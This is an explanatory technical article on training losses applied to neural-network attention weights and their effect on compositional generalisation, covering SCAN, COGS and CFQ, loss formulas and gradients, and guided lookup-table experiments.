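# Training losses on attention patterns and their effect on compositional generalisation

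## Attention, compositional tests and processing stages

An attention loss is a term added to a neural network's training objective that penalises the network when its attention weights depart from a target pattern the researcher chose beforehand. Attention weights are the numbers that determine how much each position in a sequence draws on the others. Researchers who add an attention loss usually hope that the weights will show how the network reaches its answers, and that training the network to work in the intended steps will help it cope better with new combinations of familiar parts, an ability called compositional generalisation. Neural networks have often failed tests of this ability while scoring almost perfectly on ordinary test data.

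### Queries, keys and values

A language model first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Attention moves information between these vectors. At each position, the model multiplies the vector by three matrices learned during training to get a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the queries and keys determine which positions information moves between, and the values contain the information that moves.

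To fix how much position i takes from position j, a transformer computes the dot product of i's query and j's key and divides it by the square root of d, the length of these vectors. The result is the attention logit:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

A function called the softmax then turns the logits of position i into attention weights:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

Every weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights that one position assigns add up to 1. Position i receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. With three positions and logits of 2, 0 and 0, the first position gets a weight of about 0.79 and the other two about 0.11 each. Raising the first logit to 5 increases its weight to 0.99.

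A head is a unit that does all this with its own three matrices. A transformer layer runs several heads in parallel and passes their combined result through a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. The layers run in sequence, and a model with 12 layers of 12 heads produces 144 tables of attention weights for a single sentence.

Older sequence-to-sequence models pair an encoder, which reads the input, with a decoder, which writes the output one token at a time. In their decoder-to-input attention the query comes from the decoder's current state, while the keys and values come from the encoder. The weights form a table with a row for each output token and a column for each input token, and in translation such a table looks a good deal like a word alignment. In self-attention, queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. Transformers use self-attention in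 every layer, and a language model that writes from left to right lets each position attend only to itself and to earlier ones. (The original transformer had an encoder and a decoder too, and kept decoder-to-input attention between them.)

Prescribing an attention pattern is easier in the older arrangement, because an alignment between input and output words can serve directly as the target. The right target for a head in the seventh layer of a transformer is far less obvious. By then the vector at the position of "Lyon" also contains information from neighbouring words, so weight on that position is no longer weight on that word alone. Encoders mix neighbouring words too, so the older tables also need to be read with some care. *Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks* (Jiang and Bansal, 2021) uses a transformer that avoids part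 of this problem, because in its last attention step the keys carry context but the values are vectors of single words without context.

Training lowers a loss. The task loss grows as the network gives less probability to the correct output, and an auxiliary loss is any further term that the researcher adds to it:

L = L_task + λ · L_aux

The factor λ sets how much the auxiliary term, L_aux, contributes to the total loss. In an attention loss, L_aux is a function of the attention weights. Auxiliary terms can also be based on outputs. For example, Jiang and Bansal trained their model to predict, as well as its answer, running counts of the repetitions still to come.

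### SCAN and the two kinds of split

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a data set that became the standard small example of a compositional task. A simple grammar generates 20,910 commands from 13 words, and the network has to translate each command into a sequence using six possible actions. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes RTURN JUMP repeated four times. The words "and" and "after" join two commands.

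An i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") split draws the test set from the same distribution as the training set, for instance by setting aside a random fifth of the commands. A compositional split withholds particular combinations or structures from training and tests on those. Fu and Liu (2026) state this condition formally in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, where C is the types of combination, P the primitive parts and R the rules that combine them. C_train and C_test have no member in common, while P_test lies within P_train and R_test within R_train, so the test combines parts and rules that occurred in training in ways that did not.

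Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a sequence word by word, on both kinds of split. They searched over 180 configurations, and the best scored as follows.

| Split | What training leaves out | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random (i.i.d.) | A random 20% of commands | 99.8% |
| Length | Commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | Every longer command built on "turn left" | 90.3% |
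| "Jump" | Every longer command built on "jump" | 1.2% |

The same family of networks scores 99.8% on the random split and 1.2% on the compositional split of the same small language, partly because the random split requires very little recombination. Even when Lake and Baroni trained on only 2% of the commands, every conjunction-free piece in the test set had already appeared in training, eight times on average. A network can do well by combining pieces it has already seen. Training favours any function that fits the training data, and a random test set cannot distinguish the true rule from a loose approximation, because the two agree wherever training examples are dense. The compositional split tests commands on which they differ.

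The results on the two single-word splits suggest that the network needs to see an action in context during training. LTURN occurs throughout the training outputs, because "walk left" and "jump left" need it, so the network had seen it in context even though "turn left" itself appeared only alone. In the "jump" split, JUMP appeared only alone, so nothing in the training data showed that "jump" is used like "run". The network's vector for "run" was close to that for "look" (a cosine similarity of 0.73, where 1 means the same direction), while the nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at 0.15. When Lake and Baroni added 8 longer "jump" commands to the training set, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. Even on the "turn left" split, where the overall result was good, one network handled "jump right and turn left twice" but got "jump right and turn left"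 wrong.

Transformers fail in much the same way. Jiang and Bansal examined one that solved 95.82% of the "jump" test but only 7.66% of a harder split whose training data lacked "around left twice". Given "jump around left twice", it produced the sequence for "jump around left thrice" or another command from training. It had fitted the training set perfectly by treating whole phrases as units.

The "jump" split may not be a fair test. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) concedes that a learner that sees "jump" only in isolation could reasonably conclude that it is a different kind of word. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) found that SCAN does not always capture the generalisation it was designed for, and that models that do well on it may do badly on the reverse task of turning actions into commands.

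### Processing stages

Answering the question "What is the capital of the country that Gdańsk lies in?" takes two steps, from Gdańsk to Poland and then from Poland to Warsaw. One network might follow these steps, with an identifiable part that produces an internal representation of Poland and a later part that uses it to produce Warsaw. Each part carries out a processing stage, a step of the procedure whose result later parts use. Another network might store pairs such as Gdańsk–Warsaw, Lyon–Paris and Osaka–Tokyo. It would give the same answers as the first network on the pairs it was trained on.

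The two networks differ when training includes the facts that Gdańsk is in Poland and that Warsaw is Poland's capital, but never the pair Gdańsk–Warsaw. The staged network can still answer, while the memorising one has no stored pair to retrieve. The memorising network may still guess well if it has stored Kraków–Warsaw and represents Gdańsk similarly to Kraków, which is another reason to choose the withheld cases carefully. An intervention, a deliberate change to an internal value, distinguishes the two networks more directly. If the representation of Poland is replaced with that of Japan, the staged network should answer Tokyo.

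Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, built an artificial version of this problem. Each prompt names up to five functions and then gives a short string, and the model must apply the functions to the string in order. From attention maps and linear probes (simple classifiers trained to predict a quantity from the model's internal vectors), they concluded that attention layers select which function to apply and feed-forward layers compute it. This division into stages is plausible, but a probe only shows that information is present at some point in the model, and later layers may not use it.

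Current language models can take several such steps without written reasoning. In *Think Fast* (2026), the strongest models reliably follow chains of five or six lookups this way. A correct answer on such a chain doesn't show which kind of network produced it.

### Why the two hopes are separate

Suppose the prompt lists the facts about cities and capitals, and an attention loss has trained a head to attend from Gdańsk to Poland. The answer may still come from pairs stored elsewhere in the network, in which case the attention map looks right but the network fails on the withheld pair. A network that does work in stages can also fail, because its second stage may work only for the countries that passed through it in training. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) interpret the existing studies as showing that compositional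 representations are necessary but not sufficient for compositional behaviour.

Generalisation doesn't guarantee readable internals. A network that generalises may well have to represent the parts somewhere, but it need not do so in its attention weights or in a form that a person can make out. One of Lake and Baroni's networks reached 90.0% on the "turn left" split without attention, so it had no attention map to read. The best network on the "jump" split did have attention, but it reached only 1.2%.

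### The benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers usually use two larger benchmarks, COGS and CFQ, alongside SCAN. In COGS, a model must produce the logical form of an English sentence. Some of its tests are lexical, such as one where "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject in training but as an object in the test. Others are structural. For example, phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects in training, but the test includes "The pizza in the oven burned," where such a phrase is the subject. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) counts only 3 of the 21 categories in COGS as structural. A successor, SLOG, adds 17 more structural categories. In CFQ, a model must produce database queries that answer questions, mostly about films. The CFQ splits keep the frequencies of single elements similar between training and test while making the combinations differ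 as much as possible.

Small transformers trained from scratch still generalise poorly, much as they did on SCAN. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) reports that they score 96–99% in distribution on COGS but 16–35% on the generalisation set. Scores are lowest on the structural categories, near 0%, and the literature review in *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) cites work in which even 32 layers made no difference.

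Large pretrained models have broken this pattern when given helpful prompts. In *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022) prompted OpenAI's Codex to split each sentence into simpler ones and translate these in turn. Codex reached 95.0% on CFQ and 99.2% on COGS, and the paper cites 99.7% on SCAN for an earlier version of the technique. A pretrained T5 model with 3 billion parameters had reached only 49.5% on CFQ after ordinary fine-tuning.

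Fine-tuning without such decomposition still gives uneven results. Fu and Liu trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, two open models from 2024, which scored 81–82% on COGS and 79–81% on CFQ, but only 12% and 18% on SCAN's length split. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers raised the best length-split score to 23%. These models are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so their scores don't establish an upper limit for those systems.

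A high score from a pretrained model is also hard to interpret. Drozdov and colleagues considered whether Codex had seen the test data and thought it unlikely, because plain prompting did worse (80.8% against 94.4% on a sample of CFQ). This is some evidence against exposure, but partial exposure could help a model more when it gets the problem in small pieces than when it gets it whole. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that when only the developer knows the training set, outsiders can't tell which combinations are new.

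Recent work examines what the splits measure. Moisio and colleagues think the structural failures on COGS come more from limited training data than from the transformer. When they added phrases such as "a man painting the spaceship" to the training set, as subjects and as objects, accuracy on the pizza-in-the-oven sentences rose from 0% to 32%, with wide variation between runs. When the phrases were added only as subjects, accuracy was 0.2%. They argue that a network must be trained on several kinds of noun phrase in the same slots before it treats them as interchangeable, which fits the results for "jump". Other researchers consider the structural test ill-posed because the training data doesn't determine the answer. Moisio and colleagues reply that people understand sentences with unfamiliar structures all the time.

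Pruthi and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of functions, such as sorting a string and then extracting its vowels, and tested them on sequences left out of training. Models trained only on final outputs scored from 0% to nearly 100%. Composition equivalence, where two different sequences compute the same function overall, explained much of this variation. Accuracy was around 70–80% when every test sequence had an equivalent in training and nearly zero when none did. The researchers count two sequences as equivalent if their outputs match on as little as 1% of inputs, so a split with no equivalents excludes even slight overlap. With a 95% threshold, accuracy on the split with no equivalents was still 84%, which they attribute to partial matches below the threshold.

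The other factor they identify is module coverage, the extent to which each function appears in the same positions and beside the same neighbours in training and in the test. Accuracy fell steadily as the positions in training and test differed more, even for models trained to write out every intermediate result. Those models had otherwise performed well on new sequences of the length they were trained on.

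The city question can have the same problem. "The capital of the country that X lies in" and "the seat of government of the country that X lies in" have the same answer in nearly every country, though not in the Netherlands. A network that had memorised the city-answer pairs for one question would therefore do well on a test of the other, even though the wording of every test question was new. Pruthi and colleagues would count a combination as unseen only if the overall mapping from input to output is new as well.

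## How a loss on attention weights works

Researchers first trained attention weights directly in machine translation. On Chinese–English text, word links read from the attention weights of the recurrent translation systems of the time had an error rate of 54%, against 30% for older statistical word aligners. Liu, Utiyama and colleagues (2016) cite these figures in *Neural Machine Translation with Supervised Attention*. They explain that attention does worse partly because it has to pick source words before the next target word exists, while an aligner works with both finished sentences. They ran an aligner called GIZA++ over the training data and added a penalty for attention weights that departed from its links. Their system's alignment error rate fell from 50.6% to 43.3%, and its translations gained an average of 2.2 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations.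 Mi, Wang and Ittycheriah (2016) added a similar penalty in *Supervised Attentions for Neural Machine Translation* and also improved both alignment and translation. Both teams used ordinary translation test sets, so neither tested compositional generalisation.

### Forms of the loss

An attention loss takes the place of L_aux in the total objective, L_task + λ · L_aux.

One row of an attention table holds the weights a₁ to aₙ that a single position assigns. The target pattern gives the weights t₁ to tₙ that this row should have. Both sets of weights add up to 1. The loss for a whole head is the sum or average of the losses for its rows.

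Cross-entropy compares the two rows as follows:

L = −Σⱼ tⱼ log aⱼ

If the target puts all its weight on one position, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the attention weight at that position. *Learning compositionally through attentive guidance* (Hupkes, Singh and colleagues, 2018) uses this form and averages it over the output steps.

Sometimes more than one position would be acceptable. Oren, Herzig and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, train a model to turn questions into database programs, and their aligner can link one program token to several words of the question. They take minus the log of the total weight on the permitted set P:

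L = −log Σⱼ∈P aⱼ

When only one position is permitted, this set loss equals cross-entropy. When two are permitted, the set loss is the same whether the attention weight is split evenly between them or falls entirely on one. Cross-entropy against an even split is lowest only when each of the two has a weight of 0.5.

Squared error adds up the squared differences:

L = Σⱼ (aⱼ − tⱼ)²

*Guiding Attention for Self-Supervised Learning with Transformers* (Deshpande and Narasimhan, 2020) applied it to self-attention, with targets such as putting all the weight on the next token. Mi and colleagues used the square root of this sum, taken over the whole sentence pair. Liu and colleagues also tried a loss that adds up the weight on all the aligned word pairs in a sentence before taking the log. One badly aligned word then adds little to the loss if the others are right.

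A coverage penalty needs no target pattern. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, wanted to stop a news summariser from repeating itself. They keep a running total cⱼ of the weight that each source word has received at earlier output steps, and they penalise its overlap with the current weights:

L = Σⱼ min(aⱼ, cⱼ)

Suppose the first step assigned weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If the second step repeats them, the penalty is 1, which is the maximum because the current weights add up to 1. If the second step assigns 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.4. The translation version of this loss also penalised words whose total weight stayed below 1, on the assumption that each source word needs translating about once. A summary can skip most of an article, so See and colleagues dropped that penalty. Oren and colleagues used the summarisation version to discourage their parser from ignoring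 part of a question.

Any head score that varies smoothly with the attention weights can also serve as a loss. For a score h between 0 and 1, such as the average weight on the previous token, minimising 1 − h or −log h strengthens the pattern, and minimising h suppresses it. A score that counts how often the largest weight falls on the previous token won't work, because tiny changes in the weights almost never change the count, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

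### Gradients on the attention logits

Training changes the attention weights by changing the logits. Raising one logit raises its own weight and lowers all the others in the row:

∂aⱼ/∂sₖ = aₖ(1 − aₖ) if j = k, and −aⱼaₖ otherwise

Write gⱼ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight aⱼ. The chain rule then gives one formula that covers every loss above:

∂L/∂sₖ = aₖ (gₖ − Σⱼ aⱼgⱼ)

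The bracket is the difference between gₖ and the weighted average of g over all positions, and the factor in front, aₖ, is the current weight on position k. For cross-entropy, gⱼ is −tⱼ/aⱼ, so the weighted average is −1, the weights cancel, and the gradient is aₖ − tₖ. For the set loss, gⱼ is −1/A on the permitted positions and 0 elsewhere, where A is the total permitted weight. For squared error, gⱼ is 2(aⱼ − tⱼ), and the factor aₖ does not cancel.

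For a row with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and a target at position 1, cross-entropy is −log 0.2, or 1.609, and its gradient on the logits is the weights minus the target. The gradient of squared error also requires the weighted average of the differences from the target. The differences are −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, and their weighted average is 0.2 × (−0.8) + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.18, so the gradient on the first logit is 2 × 0.2 × (−0.8 − 0.18) = −0.392. The table also includes the set loss with positions 1 and 3 permitted, and a head score equal to the weight on position 1.

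| Loss | Value | Gradient on the three logits |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.609 | (−0.8, 0.5, 0.3) |
| Squared error | 0.98 | (−0.392, 0.32, 0.072) |
| Set loss, positions 1 and 3 | 0.693 | (−0.2, 0.5, −0.3) |
| 1 − h, where h = a₁ | 0.8 | (−0.16, 0.1, 0.06) |

Gradient descent moves each logit opposite to its gradient, so all four losses raise the first logit. The set loss also raises the third logit, and by more than the first, because the gradient at each permitted position is proportional to that position's current weight. The value of the set loss doesn't depend on how the weight is divided among the permitted positions, but training on it tends to widen the gap between the position that started with the most weight and the others.

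### When the softmax is confidently wrong

Suppose the weights are instead 0.001, 0.998 and 0.001, and the target is still position 1. Cross-entropy gives a gradient of −0.999 on the first logit, which is almost the largest possible magnitude. Squared error gives −0.004, about 250 times smaller in magnitude, even though the loss is 1.994 out of a maximum of 2.

The factor aₖ causes this, because it is only 0.001 at the target position. At position 2 the factor is close to 1, but the bracket is close to zero, because a weighted average with 99.8% of its weight on position 2 is almost the same as the value at position 2. Cross-entropy avoids the problem because its derivative contains 1/aⱼ, which cancels the factor. If every logit moves by exactly its gradient, one step of cross-entropy raises the target's weight from 0.001 to 0.007, while squared error leaves it at 0.001 to three decimal places.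 The loss 1 − h has the same weakness as squared error, and using −log h instead removes it when the score covers a single row.

Squared error also gives a weak gradient when a head spreads its weight over a long sequence. If each of 500 positions gets equal weight, the gradient on the target's logit is again about −0.004.

Ordinary training can saturate a head before anyone adds an attention loss. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, analysed a simplified attention head made of a value matrix and a softmax. With a standard classification loss, training drove all the weight onto a single position, although spread-out weights could also have solved the task. A squared-error loss added late, or to a pretrained model, may therefore do little to heads that already put their weight on the wrong position.

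The measured differences between cross-entropy and squared error have been small so far. Liu and colleagues got a BLEU score of 40.0 on their development set with cross-entropy and 39.4 with squared error. Chen, Matusov and colleagues (2016), in *Guided Alignment Training for Topic-Aware Neural Machine Translation*, found squared error slightly better on product titles, with 20.8 against 20.2 for cross-entropy when the two parts of the objective were weighted equally. These comparisons applied the attention loss from the start, before the heads could saturate, which may be why squared error worked adequately. Its weak gradient could even help when the aligner is noisy, because a wrong target then has little effect on a head that has nearly all its weight elsewhere.

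### Which parameters the loss reaches

Backpropagation passes a gradient only to parameters that affect the loss. Let xⱼ be the vector at position j when it enters the layer. With W_Q, W_K and W_V as its query, key and value matrices, a self-attention head computes:

sᵢⱼ = (xᵢW_Q) · (xⱼW_K) / √d

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (xⱼW_V) W_O

W_O is the head's share of the matrix that combines the heads. The attention loss depends only on the weights aᵢⱼ, which depend on W_Q, W_K and the incoming vectors. In the worked example, a gradient step on cross-entropy moves the query towards the key of position 1 and away from the keys of positions 2 and 3. The gradient also passes through the incoming vectors to everything that produced them, including the token embeddings and the value matrices, output matrices and feed-forward networks of earlier layers.

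W_V and W_O affect only the head's output, which the attention loss doesn't depend on, so the loss gives them zero gradient. It also gives none to that layer's feed-forward network or to any later layer. Other heads in the same layer normally get no gradient either, because they run in parallel. However, many recent language models share a key matrix among several heads, and in those models the loss on one head also changes the keys of the heads that share its matrix. The attention loss therefore trains which positions a head draws on, while only the task loss trains what the head extracts from them and what later layers do with it.

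In *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models*, Garg, Peitz and colleagues (2019) trained a single head to align words so that the model could either use that head's output or depend more on the other heads. Deshpande and Narasimhan write that their loss updates all the model's parameters. This is nearly right because they guide heads in every layer, so the loss on the guided heads in layer 4, for example, also updates the value matrices in layer 3. The exceptions are the last layer's value matrices, output matrix and feed-forward network, which get no gradient from the attention loss.

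The attention loss affects what a head learns from the task loss. In Varre and colleagues' equations, the task gradient on the value at a position is proportional to the attention weight on that position. Once an attention loss has moved a head's weight to position 1, the task loss trains the head mainly on the contents of position 1. The network can then learn to use the pattern more easily, but it may still not use it, for instance if the head's values shrink towards zero.

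Recurrent models separate the two roles less cleanly. In Mi and colleagues' system, the encoder states help determine the attention weights and also supply the content that the weights select, so a loss on the weights changes the content too. That content then enters the decoder's state, which affects attention at the next step. The attention loss trains every part of the model except the small network that turns the decoder's state into a word.

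An experiment by Mi and colleagues shows that attention can improve while translation gets worse if the attention is trained without the task loss. They first trained the encoder and attention on the attention loss alone, then froze them and trained only the network that produces the words. The alignments were slightly better than the baseline's (47.44 against 45.76 on F1, which combines precision and recall), but BLEU on one test set fell from 35.59 to 28.59. Training everything jointly on both losses, with targets from the same aligner, gave a BLEU score of 36.76. The frozen encoder states probably suited alignment but lacked much of the information needed for translation.

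### Choosing the layer and the heads

To decide where to apply the loss, Garg and colleagues first measured how well each layer of a six-layer decoder learned alignments without supervision. They averaged the attention heads in each layer and compared the result with human alignments. For German–English, the error rate was 90% or more in the bottom three layers, 41.2% in the fourth, 32.6% in the fifth and 56.3% in the top layer. The fifth layer also had the lowest error rate for the two other language pairs, so they applied the loss to one of its eight heads, chosen arbitrarily.

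Other teams chose different heads to supervise. *On The Alignment Problem In Multi-Head Attention-Based Neural Machine Translation* (Alkhouli, Bretschner and Ney, 2018) added an extra head for alignment, which left the existing heads free to collect other information. *Compositional Generalization for Neural Semantic Parsing via Span-level Supervised Attention* (Yin, Fang and colleagues, 2021) supervised every decoder-to-input head in the last decoder layer of T5, so none of those heads remained free for other information. Deshpande and Narasimhan guided half the heads in every layer.

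Someone who prescribes several patterns also has to decide which head gets which. Deshpande and Narasimhan chose the assignment in advance and gave each head number the same role in all layers. In a layer with 12 heads, one attends to the next token, one to the previous token, and four to the first token, while the other six are unconstrained. A fixed assignment does little harm when training starts from scratch, because the heads in a layer are interchangeable at first. In a pretrained model, the heads already have different functions, and an arbitrary assignment may overwrite a useful one.

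The alternative is to let the choice of head vary during training, for instance by applying the loss only to whichever head currently comes closest to the pattern. This avoids overwriting heads unnecessarily, but early in training the closest head may change from batch to batch, leaving no head with a consistent training signal.

The head must also have enough information to produce its target. Garg and colleagues' alignment head had to point to the source of a word that the decoder hadn't yet written. If that word is equally likely to come from source position 2 or 5, average cross-entropy is lowest when the head gives each position a weight of 0.5, even though the target is always one or the other. The team therefore ran the decoder twice during training. They computed the translation loss from a run with the future words hidden and the attention loss from a run with the whole target sentence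 visible. On a large German–English data set, this cut the alignment error from 31.1% to 21.2% and left BLEU practically unchanged.

### Setting the loss weight and the schedule

Published values of λ range from 0.05 (Garg and colleagues) to 100 (some of Deshpande and Narasimhan's models). These values aren't comparable, because Garg and colleagues average the loss over the output words, while Deshpande and Narasimhan add it up over whole attention tables and all the guided heads. Comparisons within one set-up are more useful. Liu and colleagues used 0.3 with 1.8 million sentence pairs and 1 with only 30,000. Chen and colleagues varied the ratio between the two losses from 1:2 to 2:1, and BLEU stayed between 20.2 and 20.9 with no clear trend, compared with 18.6 for the unguided model.

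The effect of the attention loss depends on how its gradient compares with the task gradient. Under cross-entropy, a logit stops moving when λ(aₖ − tₖ) and the task gradient cancel out. If λ is 0.05 and the task gradient on that logit is 0.02, the weight can settle 0.4 away from its target. If λ is 1, the same task gradient leaves the weight 0.02 away.

The loss weight can also change during training. Deshpande and Narasimhan lowered it steadily to zero because the attention loss converges faster than the language-modelling loss. Chen and colleagues reduced it by 10% after every epoch, which helped with transcribed talks but not with product titles. They think this may be because the model can learn the alignments in talks more easily on its own. See and colleagues instead trained on the task loss first and added the coverage penalty only for a final 3,000 steps, according to *Improved Document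 Modelling with a Neural Discourse Parser* (2019).

The task doesn't necessarily need a pattern that survives after the attention loss ends. Cross-entropy against a single target position never reaches its minimum, so it keeps driving the logits apart while it is on. The task gradient passes through the same softmax and shrinks as the logits separate. By the time the attention loss ends, that gradient may be too small to move the weights. It is also zero when the head's values contribute nothing to the output.

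A softer target keeps the logits from growing without limit. Mi and colleagues spread part of each word's target weight over neighbouring source words and got slightly better translations than with the sharp target. They did this to improve the alignments and didn't test what happens when the loss ends.

### Where target patterns come from

Hand-written rules are the simplest source of target attention patterns when the researcher knows the intended procedure. In the lookup tasks of Hupkes and colleagues, the model has to apply a series of tables in the order the input names them, so the target is to attend to the input from left to right. Deshpande and Narasimhan took their rules from patterns that earlier studies found in trained transformers, such as attention to neighbouring tokens and to the markers at the ends of a text.

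Word aligners such as GIZA++ and FastAlign estimate links between source and target words from how the words occur together across many sentence pairs, so they need no human annotation. The researcher then has to turn these links into attention weights. When a target word has several links, Liu and colleagues divide the weight evenly among them. When a target word has no links, Liu and colleagues copy those of the nearest aligned word, Mi and colleagues link it to the end-of-sentence marker, and Garg and colleagues apply no loss to it. The last option seems the safest because it doesn't train the head on an arbitrary target.

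A parser can provide grammatical links, such as from a verb to its subject. In 2018, Strubell and others added information from parse trees to one head of a transformer, and Garg and colleagues took the idea of supervising a single head from that work. Recordings of where people look while they read a text or examine a picture can also serve as targets, once mapped onto words or image regions.

The targets can also come from another network. Garg and colleagues trained an ordinary translation model, extracted word links from its fifth decoder layer, and used them to supervise a second model. On the large German–English data set, they combined the links from both translation directions. The combined links were 94.2% correct but covered only 29.6% of the links in the human alignments. The second model still reduced the alignment error from 54.8% to 25.8%. Few of its targets were wrong, and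 words without links added nothing to the loss.

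## Guided reading order in lookup-table tasks

Hupkes and colleagues tested whether an attention loss could lead a network to combine known parts in new ways. They applied their loss, Attentive Guidance, to small recurrent encoder–decoders, the usual architecture for such experiments in 2018.

### The task

Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, designed the lookup-table task so that each part is trivial and the only difficulty lies in combining the parts. Each table is one of the 40,320 one-to-one mappings of the eight 3-bit strings, 000 to 111, onto themselves. The researchers picked eight tables at random, called t1 to t8 in later work. The network has to memorise all 64 entries, because knowing one table doesn't help predict another. Applying two tables in sequence gives 64 possible compositions, each with eight possible inputs.

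The input "001 t2 t1" means looking up 001 in t2, then looking up the result in t1. If t2 maps 001 to 000 and t1 maps 000 to 011, the correct output in the version that Hupkes and colleagues used is "001 000 011". These are the starting string, the intermediate result and the final result, and their attention targets are input positions 0, 1 and 2.

| Output step | Target position | Word at that position | Previous output | Correct output |
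|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 001 | none | 001 |
| Second | 1 | t2 | 001 | 000 |
| Third | 2 | t1 | 000 | 011 |

At each step, the decoder receives its own previous output and whatever its attention selects. If it attends to t1 at the last step, it has the name of the table and the string to look up, which is enough to produce the output. A network that works this way can answer any composition once it has learned the 64 single entries.

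The attention targets are the same for every two-table example, so the cross-entropy loss on them gives the model information about the reading order but not about the tables' contents.

In the earlier Gdańsk example, the intermediate answer (Poland) stayed inside the network. Here the network must output it, which makes the steps much easier to learn, with or without the attention loss. Liška and colleagues included the intermediate results to make the composition more explicit, and report that their own findings held without them.

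### How often ordinary training finds the solution

Liška and colleagues first checked that a recurrent network can represent the stepwise solution. They trained its internal state directly, assigning some units to the current table, others to the next table, and others to the input string and the output so far. Once the network had learned these states, they froze that part and trained the network on the contents of the single tables. It then answered 96% of all single-table and two-table questions correctly, although they had never trained it on these lookups in a composition.

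In a later experiment, 50,000 networks learned from inputs and outputs alone, without the extra supervision. The training data for each network covered all 64 compositions but only six of the eight inputs for each. On the two withheld inputs, average accuracy was 19.6%. About 2% of the networks scored above 80%, and 0.75% scored above 90%. For comparison, networks averaged 4.56% when the names of the compositions had no consistent relation to the tables in them.

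The starting weights made little difference. Liška and colleagues trained networks 1,000 times from one of the best sets of starting weights and 1,000 times from one of the worst, and got similar spreads of results. They therefore think the random order of the training examples determines the outcome. Even the successful networks seem to have treated "t2 t1" as a single code for one composition. Networks trained on only some of the compositions did poorly on the others.

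A test on withheld inputs can't detect this, because every pair of tables occurs in training. Hupkes and colleagues therefore added two harder tests, and *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks* (Baan, Leible and colleagues, 2019) added a fourth.

| Test | What training leaves out |
|---|---|
| Held-out inputs | Two of the eight inputs for each composition |
| Held-out compositions | Eight compositions of t1 to t6, with all their inputs |
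| Held-out tables | Every composition that pairs t7 or t8 with another table |
| New compositions | Every composition made up only of t7 and t8 |

This leaves 168 two-table examples for training, from 28 compositions with six inputs each. Tables t7 and t8 appear in training only on their own, as "jump" does in SCAN's "jump" split.

### Results with and without the attention loss

Hupkes and colleagues trained the same architecture with and without the attention loss, in many sizes and with several ways of computing attention. The baselines, trained without this loss, fitted the training data almost perfectly but never averaged more than 30% on the held-out data. Their test loss rose during training, a sign of overfitting, while the guided networks' test loss kept falling. Guided networks needed a fairly large hidden layer to generalise well, but even the smallest did better than the larger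 baselines.

The researchers then took the best configuration of each kind and trained eight networks on newly generated tables. The guided networks were nearly perfect on held-out inputs and did well on held-out compositions. Accuracy was slightly lower on held-out tables, where some networks did not score perfectly.

Baan and colleagues trained five networks of each kind and published every score. The two kinds have the same architecture once training ends, so any difference between them comes from the training loss.

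| Network | Held-out inputs | Held-out compositions | Held-out tables | New compositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Guided 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Guided 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Guided 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Guided 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Baseline 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Baseline 2 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
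| Baseline 3 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Baseline 4 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Baseline 5 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Baan and colleagues also report average scores on new compositions of 0.82 for guided networks and 0.01 for unguided ones. These averages cover three networks of each kind and match the first three rows of each group. Over all five networks of each kind, the averages are 0.87 and 0.02. The gap is very large either way, though the guided networks vary a good deal. The scores on new compositions are all multiples of 1/32, as expected from four compositions with eight inputs each, so 0.97 means one mistake and 0.69 means ten.

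In the two hardest tests, a composition with held-out tables uses t7 or t8 once, while a new composition uses them twice. If each use could fail independently, the guided score on new compositions would be roughly the square of the guided score on held-out tables. The squares of the held-out scores, 0.85, 0.98, 0.88, 0.98 and 0.94, are 0.72, 0.96, 0.77, 0.96 and 0.88, all close to the measured scores on new compositions. A network that performs each lookup as a separate step would be expected to produce this pattern, although five networks and 32 questions are thin evidence.

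On new compositions, the baselines do worse than a network that gets the first table right and then guesses, which would have an accuracy of about 0.125. The baselines probably also get the first lookup wrong when another table follows it, even though they learned t7 and t8 individually.

### A smaller gain on symbol rewriting

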